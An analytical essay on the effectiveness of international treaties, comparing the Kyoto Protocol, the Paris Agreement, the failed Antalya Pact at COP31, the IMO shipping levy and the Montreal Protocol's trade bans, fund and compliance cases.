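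Trade treaties are easier to enforce, whoever joins, because a government that lowers a tariff for another country can raise it again for that country alone. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) enforcement relies on this exchange of concessions. Human rights treaties have nothing similar, because no government loses a concession when another mistreats its own citizens. Pollution does harm other countries, but they can't withhold the benefits of their own cuts from the polluter alone.

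But many governments also want freer trade for its own sake, or have exporters who press for it, so some would have opened their markets without a treaty. The WTO's penalties also depend on consensus, because every member must accept the appointment of its appeal judges. The United States blocked appointments until too few judges remained to hear an appeal in December 2019.

Hoffman and colleagues also found measurable effects for treaties negotiated through economic bodies, such as the WTO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but not for those negotiated through UN agencies or human rights organisations. This partly repeats the trade result, since economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties.

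Effects also tended to shrink as the number of countries negotiating grew, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think that larger groups working by consensus may weaken a text to accommodate everyone, which would make vetoes the cause. But as in the laboratory, group size alone does little to distinguish the three explanations. The WTO, with more than 160 members, doesn't fit the pattern well.

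### Evidence that treaties do work

Other researchers have judged environmental treaties more favourably, partly because they asked a different question. In 2000, Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a score that runs from 0, if a treaty changes nothing, to 1, if it achieves the best joint outcome. The three-country treaty in the standard model scores 0.12 on this measure. Helm and Sprinz applied it to European agreements on sulphur and nitrogen oxides and found that the agreements had helped but had fallen well short of the best outcome. In 2002, a team led by Edward Miles and Arild Underdal examined 14 environmental regimes and found that most had changed behaviour in the right direction, but far fewer had come close to solving the problem.

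Both results rely heavily on expert judgments about what would have happened without the treaty. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova instead used statistics in a 2005 study of the Helsinki Protocol, under which European countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. They found that countries that ratified cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol had no discernible effect once they accounted for which countries had chosen to ratify.

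Helm and Sprinz's results conflict less with those of Hoffman and colleagues than they appear to. A treaty that achieves a fifth of what it could will score above zero on Helm and Sprinz's measure, but its effect may be too small to detect in a pooled estimate.

The two sides measured different things about reporting. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, start from research showing that states which report to human rights monitoring bodies tend to improve their practices. They argue that writing and defending a report teaches officials about the rules and gives local campaigners something to use. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether treaties with reporting clauses do better than treaties without them. A reporting clause may help the governments that take it seriously without raising the average, because many others ignore it. Governments that report carefully may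 also have already been planning to improve.

The review's own findings are the strongest challenge to the view that treaties work only through enforcement. Hoffman writes that effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from its ratification, and absent from its entry into force, when it becomes legally binding. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says that the negotiations, which bring press coverage and contact between governments, may matter more than enforcing a law several years later. If he is right, a treaty that software agents settled in an afternoon might lose much of its effect. But governments may also sign after they have begun to change their policies, and the improvement would then appear at signing even if the talks had contributed nothing.

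*Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary on the agreement that World Health Organization members adopted that year, also says that softer mechanisms have secured compliance. But on health, it reports that countries assess their own readiness for epidemics in annual reports that are easy to manipulate, and that some refused to share data, vaccines or drugs in past emergencies.

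The evidence modestly favours free riding over bargaining costs. Governments negotiated and signed a treaty in all 53 cases, but outside trade and finance their behaviour changed too little for researchers to detect it reliably. Free riding predicts both this result and the better record of treaties that can withhold benefits from violators. The link with penalty clauses adds only a little support, because few treaties have them and governments choose which ones do. Shallow commitments could equally result from vetoes during drafting. A sample of signed treaties can't show how many others failed because bargaining costs were too high or because one government refused to sign.

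## Climate agreements from Kyoto to the Antalya summit

Climate negotiations have produced both signed treaties and failed texts, so they can provide evidence that is missing from a sample of signed treaties. Governments have negotiated over climate change almost continuously since 1991. In 1992 they agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which commits its members to prevent dangerous warming but sets no binding limit on anyone's emissions. The members have held a two-week conference, known as a COP, every year since 1995 except 2020, and officials usually meet for another two weeks each June. COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, had 124,611 registered participants, a record according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

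For more than thirty years, any government with a climate proposal has had a forum in which to raise it. Negotiating still isn't equally easy for everyone, because small island states can't send a delegate to every meeting. Harstad remarks that economists have only two global climate agreements to learn from, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Kyoto set binding emissions limits for a few countries, while Paris asks every member to choose its own target.

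### Kyoto and the countries that left

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for about three dozen industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Together, the limits amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

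The United States' decision not to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto. Under its minimum participation rule, the protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that had together emitted at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so the others could reach at most 64% without the United States and 47% without both. Russia had little to lose by joining, since its limit was its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. But it ratified only in November 2004, after obtaining a larger allowance for its forests in 2001 and, in May 2004, the EU's support for its entry to the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had agreed on the text.

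Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. If its allowance was 500 million tons and it emitted 600 million, its next allowance would shrink by 130 million tons. But countries negotiated the next allowance themselves, so an offender could demand one that was 130 million tons larger, or refuse to accept any limit. The protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the members never adopted one.

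Canada had promised under Kyoto to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on other countries' surplus permits. The protocol allowed withdrawal, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended, so Canada faced no penalty for missing its limit. The case fits Barrett's claim that a treaty must deter leaving before it can deter cheating.

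Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members of the Kyoto Protocol but accepted no emission limits for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period took effect on the period's last day.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen reported in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed and took a full part in Kyoto's first period had met their limits, although nine needed permits or credits from elsewhere. Some former communist countries had plenty to sell because their limits were far above their emissions.

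It is harder to establish whether the limits cut emissions. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, compared each major emitter with a mix of places that had no limits, weighted to match that emitter's emissions in earlier years. They found very little evidence that the limits had made a difference. The economist Nada Maamoun, however, estimated that emissions in countries that ratified the protocol were about 7% lower than they would have been without it, as she explained in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*.

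Some of that reduction may have come from factories moving abroad. Economists who also counted the emissions from making imported goods found that Kyoto limits cut domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the total emissions from what people consumed. To address the selection problem, they used membership of the International Criminal Court, which was correlated with accepting Kyoto limits but should not affect emissions in any other way.

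### Paris and the gap between pledges and goals

Governments tried and failed in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on limits for all large emitters. Under the Paris Agreement, each country instead chooses its own pledge, reports on its progress and makes a new pledge every five years, which should go further than the last. A country has to adopt policies aimed at meeting its pledge but has no legal duty to meet it. The treaty's compliance committee must work in a "non-punitive" way.

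According to Harstad, Kyoto's top-down bargaining over limits tends to produce demanding agreements with few members, while the pledge-and-review procedure used in Paris attracted more members by requiring less of each. Nearly every country joined the Paris agreement. According to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*, only Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States are outside it, and the United States is the only country ever to have left.

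The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021. It gave notice of the second on 27 January 2025, with effect from 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025). On 27 February 2026 it also gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention itself, which no country had done before. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and until then the country remains a member of the body that organises the talks.

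The remaining members' pledges fall far short of their shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2025, measured as carbon dioxide. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports UNEP's latest assessment that exceeding 1.5°C is now unavoidable, and that returning to it after the smallest possible overshoot would require cutting emissions by 18% by 2030 and by 45%, or about 26 billion tons, by 2035. If every country kept its current pledge, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and by 11–15%, or 6 to 9 billion tons, by 2035.

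UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A year earlier, it expected 2.3–2.5°C if pledges were kept. The gap between the policy and pledge estimates has narrowed mainly because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations. Under President Biden, the United States had promised to cut its emissions by 61–66% by 2035. Instead, they rose by 133 million tons in 2025, which was 70% of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew, as Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports.

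The American withdrawal doesn't fit the standard model of free riding well. In that model a country leaves to escape a burden, but the United States could have stayed in the Paris Agreement, made a weak pledge and missed it without penalty. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, justified leaving the convention and other bodies by calling them wasteful and a threat to American sovereignty. The kind of domestic politics Jessica Green describes probably explains the withdrawal better than a calculation of what other countries would do. Still, the United States keeps any benefit from other countries' cuts, and nobody has penalised it for leaving. No other country has followed, perhaps because the burden of staying is so small.

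### How the Antalya Pact failed

Each COP usually ends with a cover decision, a political statement that sums up what governments have agreed and what they intend to do next. It does not require any country to cut emissions. Turkey, which hosted COP31, and Australia, which led the negotiations, drafted one called the "Antalya Pact".

The COP31 summit in Antalya was due to end on Friday 20 November 2026. On Sunday, more than 44 hours after the scheduled close, its president, Murat Kurum, declared that the governments had not adopted the pact. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that no COP had ended without a cover decision since 2009.

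The convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule. They work under draft rules of procedure and take nearly all decisions by consensus, so in principle any one of almost 200 countries can block a text. Chairs have sometimes declared decisions adopted despite an objection, as they did with Bolivia's in Cancún in 2010 and Russia's in Doha in 2012. But a chair could hardly ignore the whole of the EU, or Saudi Arabia and Russia together.

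The dispute in Antalya was mostly about fossil fuels. In 2023, governments had agreed for the first time to call for a "transition away" from them. Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, according to Bloomberg's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026), while Switzerland, Panama and others insisted that the summit speed up the transition. Members of the oil exporters' group OPEC, led by Saudi Arabia, also opposed language on fossil fuels. The final draft referred to the 2023 deal without naming coal, oil or gas. It also supported carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at power stations and factories, allowing them to keep burning fossil fuels.

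The EU, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize were among the parties that rejected this draft. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, told Agence France-Presse that oil states had "hijacked" the summit, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*.

Others blame the EU. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, says the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. It also reports that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weaknesses. India's closing statement supports this. Speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, India criticised parts of the text but said the group was prepared to move forward, according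 to Hindustan Times' *No deal*.

The two sides also disagree about numbers. The European Parliament's researchers count more than 130 countries that refused a text without fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung's sources say more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand. These add up to over 230, but only 196 countries were at the summit. This may be partly because the demands differed. Chatterjee and Kung count opponents of a "roadmap" for the transition, and a country could want the pact to repeat the words of 2023 without wanting a roadmap. A country could also want those words without refusing a text that lacked them. Neither account is neutral, since the EU was a party to the dispute and Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed negotiators.

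### Free riding or holding out

The pact failed because countries on both sides held out. Russia and the Saudi-led group withheld their consent until the fossil fuel language was removed, and the EU and its allies then refused to accept the pact without it. The EU's veto came last, but that doesn't make the EU more responsible than Russia, because no text could have met both sides' demands.

The difficulty of bargaining did play some part. Chatterjee and Kung report that several groups of developing countries had not heard from the presidency since Thursday 19 November, and that new texts appeared only in the early hours of Sunday, when many delegations were leaving. Better software might have helped the presidency consult everybody and circulate drafts sooner. But it would have been most useful to governments that could accept several versions of the text, and those governments were not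 the ones blocking it.

Side payments might have changed some positions, but the EU had ruled out new climate finance before the talks began. In 2025 governments had promised to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the figure to be tripled. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, reports pledges of about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, whose target for 2026 to 2029 is at least $1.2 billion. This looks more like free riding, because each rich country gains if poor countries adapt but would rather the others paid. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, would lose oil revenue if the world stopped burning fossil fuels, so it may prefer no effective agreement, and money for adaptation would probably not buy its consent.

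Free riding is also a better explanation than the vetoes for why emissions remain so high. The consensus rule does not prevent a country from pledging a deeper cut or closing its coal plants. If the 130 countries had been able to outvote the others, the summit would have adopted its sentence on fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia and Russia would have kept exporting oil and gas.

Governments adopted 46 decisions in Antalya. They moved the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement and settled a long-standing dispute over how to govern it. They also extended a work programme on helping workers through the energy transition by three years and made further decisions on carbon markets. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the outcomes on the energy transition and on help for countries after climate disasters as fairly limited or procedural. Governments reached consensus on decisions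 that placed little burden on any member, but not on the programme on cutting emissions, to which Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, or on an agenda item about how the convention makes its decisions. Under the draft rules, both items will return at the next COP.

Many of the more specific promises were voluntary. About 80 countries signed up to a global goal of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035. They didn't need other countries' consent, but the goal doesn't require the electricity to come from clean sources.

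### A price at the border

The EU has tried to reach countries outside any agreement with a carbon border charge, which has applied since January 2026 to imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The importer pays roughly what an EU producer would pay for the same emissions, less any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid at home.

Making a ton of steel in a coal-fired furnace emits about two tons of carbon dioxide. If the EU's carbon price is €80, the full charge on imports is €160 per ton of steel. If the exporting country has a carbon price of €20, the foreign producer has already paid €40 at home, and the importer pays the remaining €120 to the EU. By raising its own price to €80, the exporting country could collect all €160 itself. The charge is much smaller in the first years because EU producers still get most of their permits free, and it will reach its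 full level only in 2034.

Exporters have complained about the EU's carbon border charge, and some have adapted. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) reports that India calls the charge a non-tariff barrier. Many developing countries criticised it again in Antalya. Russia opened a case against it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. It already had a net-zero target, so the charge was probably not its only reason. The United States used its bargaining power in trade talks, and in August 2025 the EU promised to work on further flexibility for small American firms.

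Nordhaus's climate club would put a tariff on everything an outsider sells to members, while the EU's carbon border charge covers only a few goods and depends on the emissions from making them. A country can therefore send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge also applies equally to members of the Paris Agreement and countries that have left it.

### The shipping levy

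The rules that governments drafted for ships would have been harder to avoid. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, regulates pollution from ships, and ports can inspect any visiting ship, whatever flag it flies. A country that stays out of the rules therefore can't exempt its ships from them in a member's ports.

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft net-zero framework by 63 votes to 16. It would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of shipping emissions, and charge them for emissions above two limits that tighten over time. For 2028, the limits were 4% and 17% below the 2008 average for emissions per unit of energy. A ship would pay $380 for each ton above the looser limit and $100 for each ton between the two.

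Suppose a ship burns 1,000 tons of fuel oil and emits 3,700 tons of greenhouse gases, the average rate in 2008. It would pay $380 per ton on 4% of its emissions (148 tons) and $100 per ton on the next 13% (481 tons), for a total of about $104,000, or $104 per ton of fuel. The money would go into a fund that rewards cleaner ships and helps developing countries.

The IMO can decide by vote, so no single country could block the framework as one could in Antalya. Final adoption needed two-thirds of the votes. Before the meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the levy. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. The 49 countries that voted against the delay were fewer than the 63 that had approved the draft six months earlier, though a vote for delay was not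 the same as a vote against the framework.

The United States could have stayed out of a climate treaty without penalty, but it could not easily keep its ships out of this one, which gave it a reason to stop other states from adopting it. A rule that free riders can't easily avoid may therefore face stronger opposition before it takes effect. Majority voting also doesn't protect small states from a powerful state that can punish them for how they vote.

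Negotiators met for five days in November 2026, with nearly 1,400 registered participants, and the committee met the following week until 4 December, but there is still no decision. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the framework. But the meeting produced only a weaker outline for further talks. The outline replaces the two limits with one that would split at a date not yet set. It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping and keeping the returns, as a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that talks resume in April 2027 and that ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

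### The case for Paris

Defenders of the Paris Agreement argue that it was meant to work through regular public pledges, not penalties. The pledges were supposed to make cutting emissions normal for governments and lead investors to expect growing demand for clean technology. As companies built more of it, the price would fall, so the next round of pledges would cost less to meet. If this works, the agreement gradually turns a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where countries cut emissions out of self-interest.

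UNEP finds that since 2015 the world has added renewable capacity three times as fast as expected, and solar seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but by 0.8% a year since 2016. In 2025, renewables made up more than 90% of new power capacity worldwide, even though the United States had announced that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports that Ani Dasgupta, president of the World Resources Institute, blamed political leaders, not the agreement, for the outcome in Antalya.

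Showing that the agreement caused these changes is much harder. The price of solar panels had already fallen by about 80% between 2009 and 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Forecasters had also underestimated solar power for years before Paris, so growth beyond their forecasts is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Emissions growth slowed partly because of the pandemic and slower economic growth in China. Paris probably helped by giving governments a shared goal and a timetable, but no one can observe what would have happened without it.

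Cheap technology also helps more with building new plants than with closing old ones. The path with the smallest overshoot requires the world to cut coal-fired electricity by at least 75% by 2035, so many plants that still run profitably would have to close. Their owners and workers would lose out, even if solar power is the cheapest replacement. In the United States, the Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open longer than their owners had planned.

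## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The ozone layer is a global good that governments have protected far better than the climate. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam, and these gases carry chlorine up to the ozone layer. One chlorine atom can react with up to 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009). A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so countries could free ride on ozone protection as they do on climate protection.

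Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to cut their use of five CFCs to half the 1986 level by the late 1990s. Later meetings turned this into a complete phase-out, due by 1996 in industrialised countries, and added other chemicals. Every country has joined the protocol, and members have ended about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

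### Reasons to join

Article 16 of the protocol set a minimum participation rule. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. No government therefore had to limit its own industry while most of the big consumers stayed out. The European Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December 1988, and 30 parties had joined by the end of that month.

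Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1 January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from these countries. From 1 January 1993 they could not export them there either, and a ban on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, followed that year. Members could exempt an outside country that met the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it, so the restrictions penalised free riding rather than simply the failure to sign.

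Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the original substances per person each year could wait ten years before the limits applied. The final schedule required industrialised countries to phase out halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, and gave developing countries until 2010 for both. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined.

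In 1993, a country with no CFC factory was better off joining the protocol even if it didn't care about the ozone layer. If it stayed out, it couldn't buy refrigerant from any member, and almost all the producers were members. If it joined, it could go on buying CFCs for years, and the protocol's fund would pay to convert its factories. A large country with its own CFC plants had less to fear from the trade ban, because it could supply itself and would lose only its trade with members.

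The protocol also limited vetoes. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, explains that an amendment, which adds a new chemical, binds only the members that ratify it. An adjustment, which tightens the timetable for a chemical already on the list, binds every member automatically. A member therefore could not escape a faster phase-out of CFCs by refusing to ratify it.

### What the joining dates show

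UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) lists the date each party joined, so readers can count how many joined after each measure.

| Period | What had changed | Parties joining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 1988 | Treaty open, not yet in force | 30 | 30 |
| 1989 | Treaty in force, import ban a year away | 22 | 52 |
| January to June 1990 | Import ban in force | 6 | 58 |
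| July 1990 to December 1991 | Fund agreed in London | 15 | 73 |
| 1992 | Export ban a year away | 23 | 96 |
| 1993 | Export ban in force | 34 | 130 |
| 1994 to 2009 | No comparable new measure on CFCs | 66 | 196 |

The rush came in 1992 and 1993, when 57 parties joined. Of the 23 that joined in 1992, 17 did so in the second half of the year. One would expect this pattern if small importers feared losing their supplies. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in February 1992.

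The dates also fit other explanations. The London meeting's amendment, which made the fund permanent, came into force in August 1992, in the middle of the rush. Five of the 57 were new states, such as Slovenia and Slovakia, that took over the obligations of the countries they had left. Governments were also joining other environmental treaties. The climate convention has no trade ban, yet more than 100 countries ratified it within three years of its opening in June 1992.

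For China and India, money from the fund seems to have mattered more than the import ban. China joined the parent treaty of 1985, which contains no limits, in September 1989. It stayed out of the protocol for the first 17 months of the ban and joined on 14 June 1991, a year after governments had agreed on the fund. On the same day, it accepted the amendment containing the fund. India joined the protocol and accepted the amendment on 19 June 1992.

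China and India behaved differently when the next chemicals came up. A 1992 amendment limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are milder substitutes for CFCs, but neither country ratified it for more than ten years. Article 4 bans trade in a chemical with countries that have not accepted the limits on it, and the ban for HCFCs was due to start on 1 January 2004. India ratified the amendment in March 2003 and China in April. This timing is the best evidence in the list that the trade ban influenced large countries as well as small ones, although it could be a coincidence.

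Barrett argues that the ban deterred countries from staying out. Members hardly ever used it, but that doesn't count against his argument, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. He thinks the payments made the threat fair, since some countries had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. He also thinks the ban plainly breaks the world trade law against discriminating between countries, though no government had complained when he wrote in 1999. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, credits the ban and the fund jointly for the high membership among developing countries.

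The negotiators disagreed about the purpose of the trade ban. Duncan Brack reports in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) that some saw it chiefly as a way to maximise participation, while others thought it was meant to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, with wider participation as a side effect.

### Gains from acting alone

The rival explanation is that the main producers never faced much of a prisoner's dilemma. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the costs and benefits to the United States up to 2165, in 1985 dollars.

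| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the 1987 treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Only the US makes the cuts | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

The EPA's estimates implied that the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals alone. Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths over many generations, so the figure depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life and the weight given to the distant future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit tenfold, it would still have been more than six times the cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used these figures in 2007 to explain why the United States led on ozone and not on climate. For the Kyoto Protocol, he cited estimates of $325 billion in costs to the country and $12 billion in benefits.

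The figures also show why the United States wanted other countries to join. Their participation added about $2,200 billion to its benefit, while the fund's budget for its first three years was at most $240 million. If the EPA was even roughly right, the fund was well worth the money for rich countries. In Barrett's view, the difficulty was making sure that rich countries kept paying poor ones, rather than getting rich countries to cut their own emissions.

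An estimate commissioned by the Canadian government in 1997 put the worldwide cost of the protocol up to 2060 at $235 billion. It put the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting more than 300,000 avoided deaths from skin cancer.

Industry had its own reasons to support limits. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and by 1986 American manufacturers expected stricter rules at home, so they preferred limits that would also bind their foreign competitors. That year DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel linked CFCs to the loss of ozone, DuPont announced it would stop making them. The substitutes sold for more than CFCs, and companies that could make them stood to gain from a phase-out.

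In a 1997 paper, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries made larger cuts between 1986 and 1989 than the protocol yet required. Richer countries cut more, as one would expect if each country had simply followed its own interests. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that governments had at first agreed to cuts they were ready to make anyway. The trade ban had not yet begun, so it can't have caused these cuts directly. But governments had been negotiating since 1986 and signed in 1987, and companies may have cut early because they expected the treaty.

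The two explanations cover different countries and years. Self-interest accounts well for the United States and other rich countries in the 1980s. It is much weaker at explaining why a poor country with few refrigerators and more urgent problems would give up a cheap chemical, or why producers did not move there. The trade ban, the fund and the grace periods account for those decisions, but they were introduced within a few years of each other. No group of countries faced the ban without the fund, so we can't tell how many would have joined with only one of them.

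This gives little support to the bargaining-cost explanation. Negotiating was expensive, and a meeting of governments had to agree on every change, yet countries joined when the terms gave them a reason to.

### When Russia could not comply

The Soviet Union joined in November 1988 on the same terms as other industrialised countries. When it collapsed, Russia inherited its obligations and most of its CFC factories. In May 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined it in a statement asking for five more years. Bulgaria and Poland had some hope of meeting the deadline, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had none.

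The members sent the request to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten countries that can question a member and recommend a response but can't punish anyone. Until then, the committee had dealt mostly with missing data. When it summoned countries that had failed to report, half of those that attended brought some data or had just submitted it. Mauritania reported almost immediately after a threat to cut off its money from the fund. Victor concludes that the committee's gentle approach worked better because harsher measures could follow.

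The committee did not grant the five countries a general extension. In December 1995 the members adopted Decision VII/18, which allowed Russia to export the controlled chemicals to Belarus, Ukraine and other industrialised members of the group of former Soviet states, provided that nobody re-exported them. Russia had to report on its progress every year, and it would not receive international aid until it had settled any questions the committee had about its conduct. The members adopted the decision "by consensus" over Russia's objection, as has also happened in the climate talks.

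According to Victor, some developing countries wanted to tighten the limits on Russian exports, but their changes made the text more ambiguous. It did not explicitly ban direct sales to developing countries. He suspected that lax Russian controls would make other countries' limits on imports more important.

Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so its aid came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. By 1996 Russia owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million in contributions, and complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help. The GEF would finance only members that had ratified the London amendment, and would not pay for further projects there until the committee had approved Russia's plan.

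Russian production fell from 118,000 tons in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998, according to the World Bank. The economic collapse must account for a large part of this. But edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that Russia still had about half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons in 1998, so production could have recovered with the economy. Ten donor countries and the GEF therefore paid seven companies $17.3 million to close their plants. The companies received the money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years. The GEF put the cost at about 20 cents per kilogram of CFCs or their equivalent.

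Russian CFC production ended in December 2000, five years after the deadline. Russia in effect got the delay it had asked for, but it had to accept supervision and limits on where it could sell CFCs in the meantime. Barrett credits an implicit threat to restrict Russia's trade. The money probably mattered at least as much, but the two effects can't be separated because the members applied both at once.

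Victor also found that many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade ban without knowing how they would meet the limits, and that they then opposed a strong procedure for punishing members that failed to meet them. A harsh penalty for staying out of a treaty can therefore make it harder to agree on penalties for breaking its terms.

### The missing CFC-11

Russia announced its own breach, but scientists discovered the next serious one by measuring the air. It involved CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing insulation foam. Members had reported almost no production of it since 2006.

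The atmosphere held roughly 5 million tons of CFC-11 in the early 2010s, and sunlight destroys about 2% of it, or 100,000 tons, each year. If old foam and refrigerators leak 50,000 tons a year, the total should fall by 50,000 tons. If it falls by only 35,000, somebody is releasing 15,000 tons more than expected. Researchers can make this calculation without anybody's permission or any need to trust government figures.

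In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25%, although changes in air circulation could account for up to half of that. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which meant the source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases, which pointed to eastern Asia.

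Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tons more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase. They used measurements from two stations downwind of China, on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found foam makers in several provinces who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Nobody has traced the rest of the increase, partly because few stations can detect emissions from other parts of the world.

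China had agreed in 1999 to close its CFC plants in return for $150 million from the fund, and had reported doing so. The government denied that the illegal production was on the scale the measurements implied, but it sent out inspectors and closed the workshops they found. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tons, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tons, about 10,000 tons below their 2014–2017 level.

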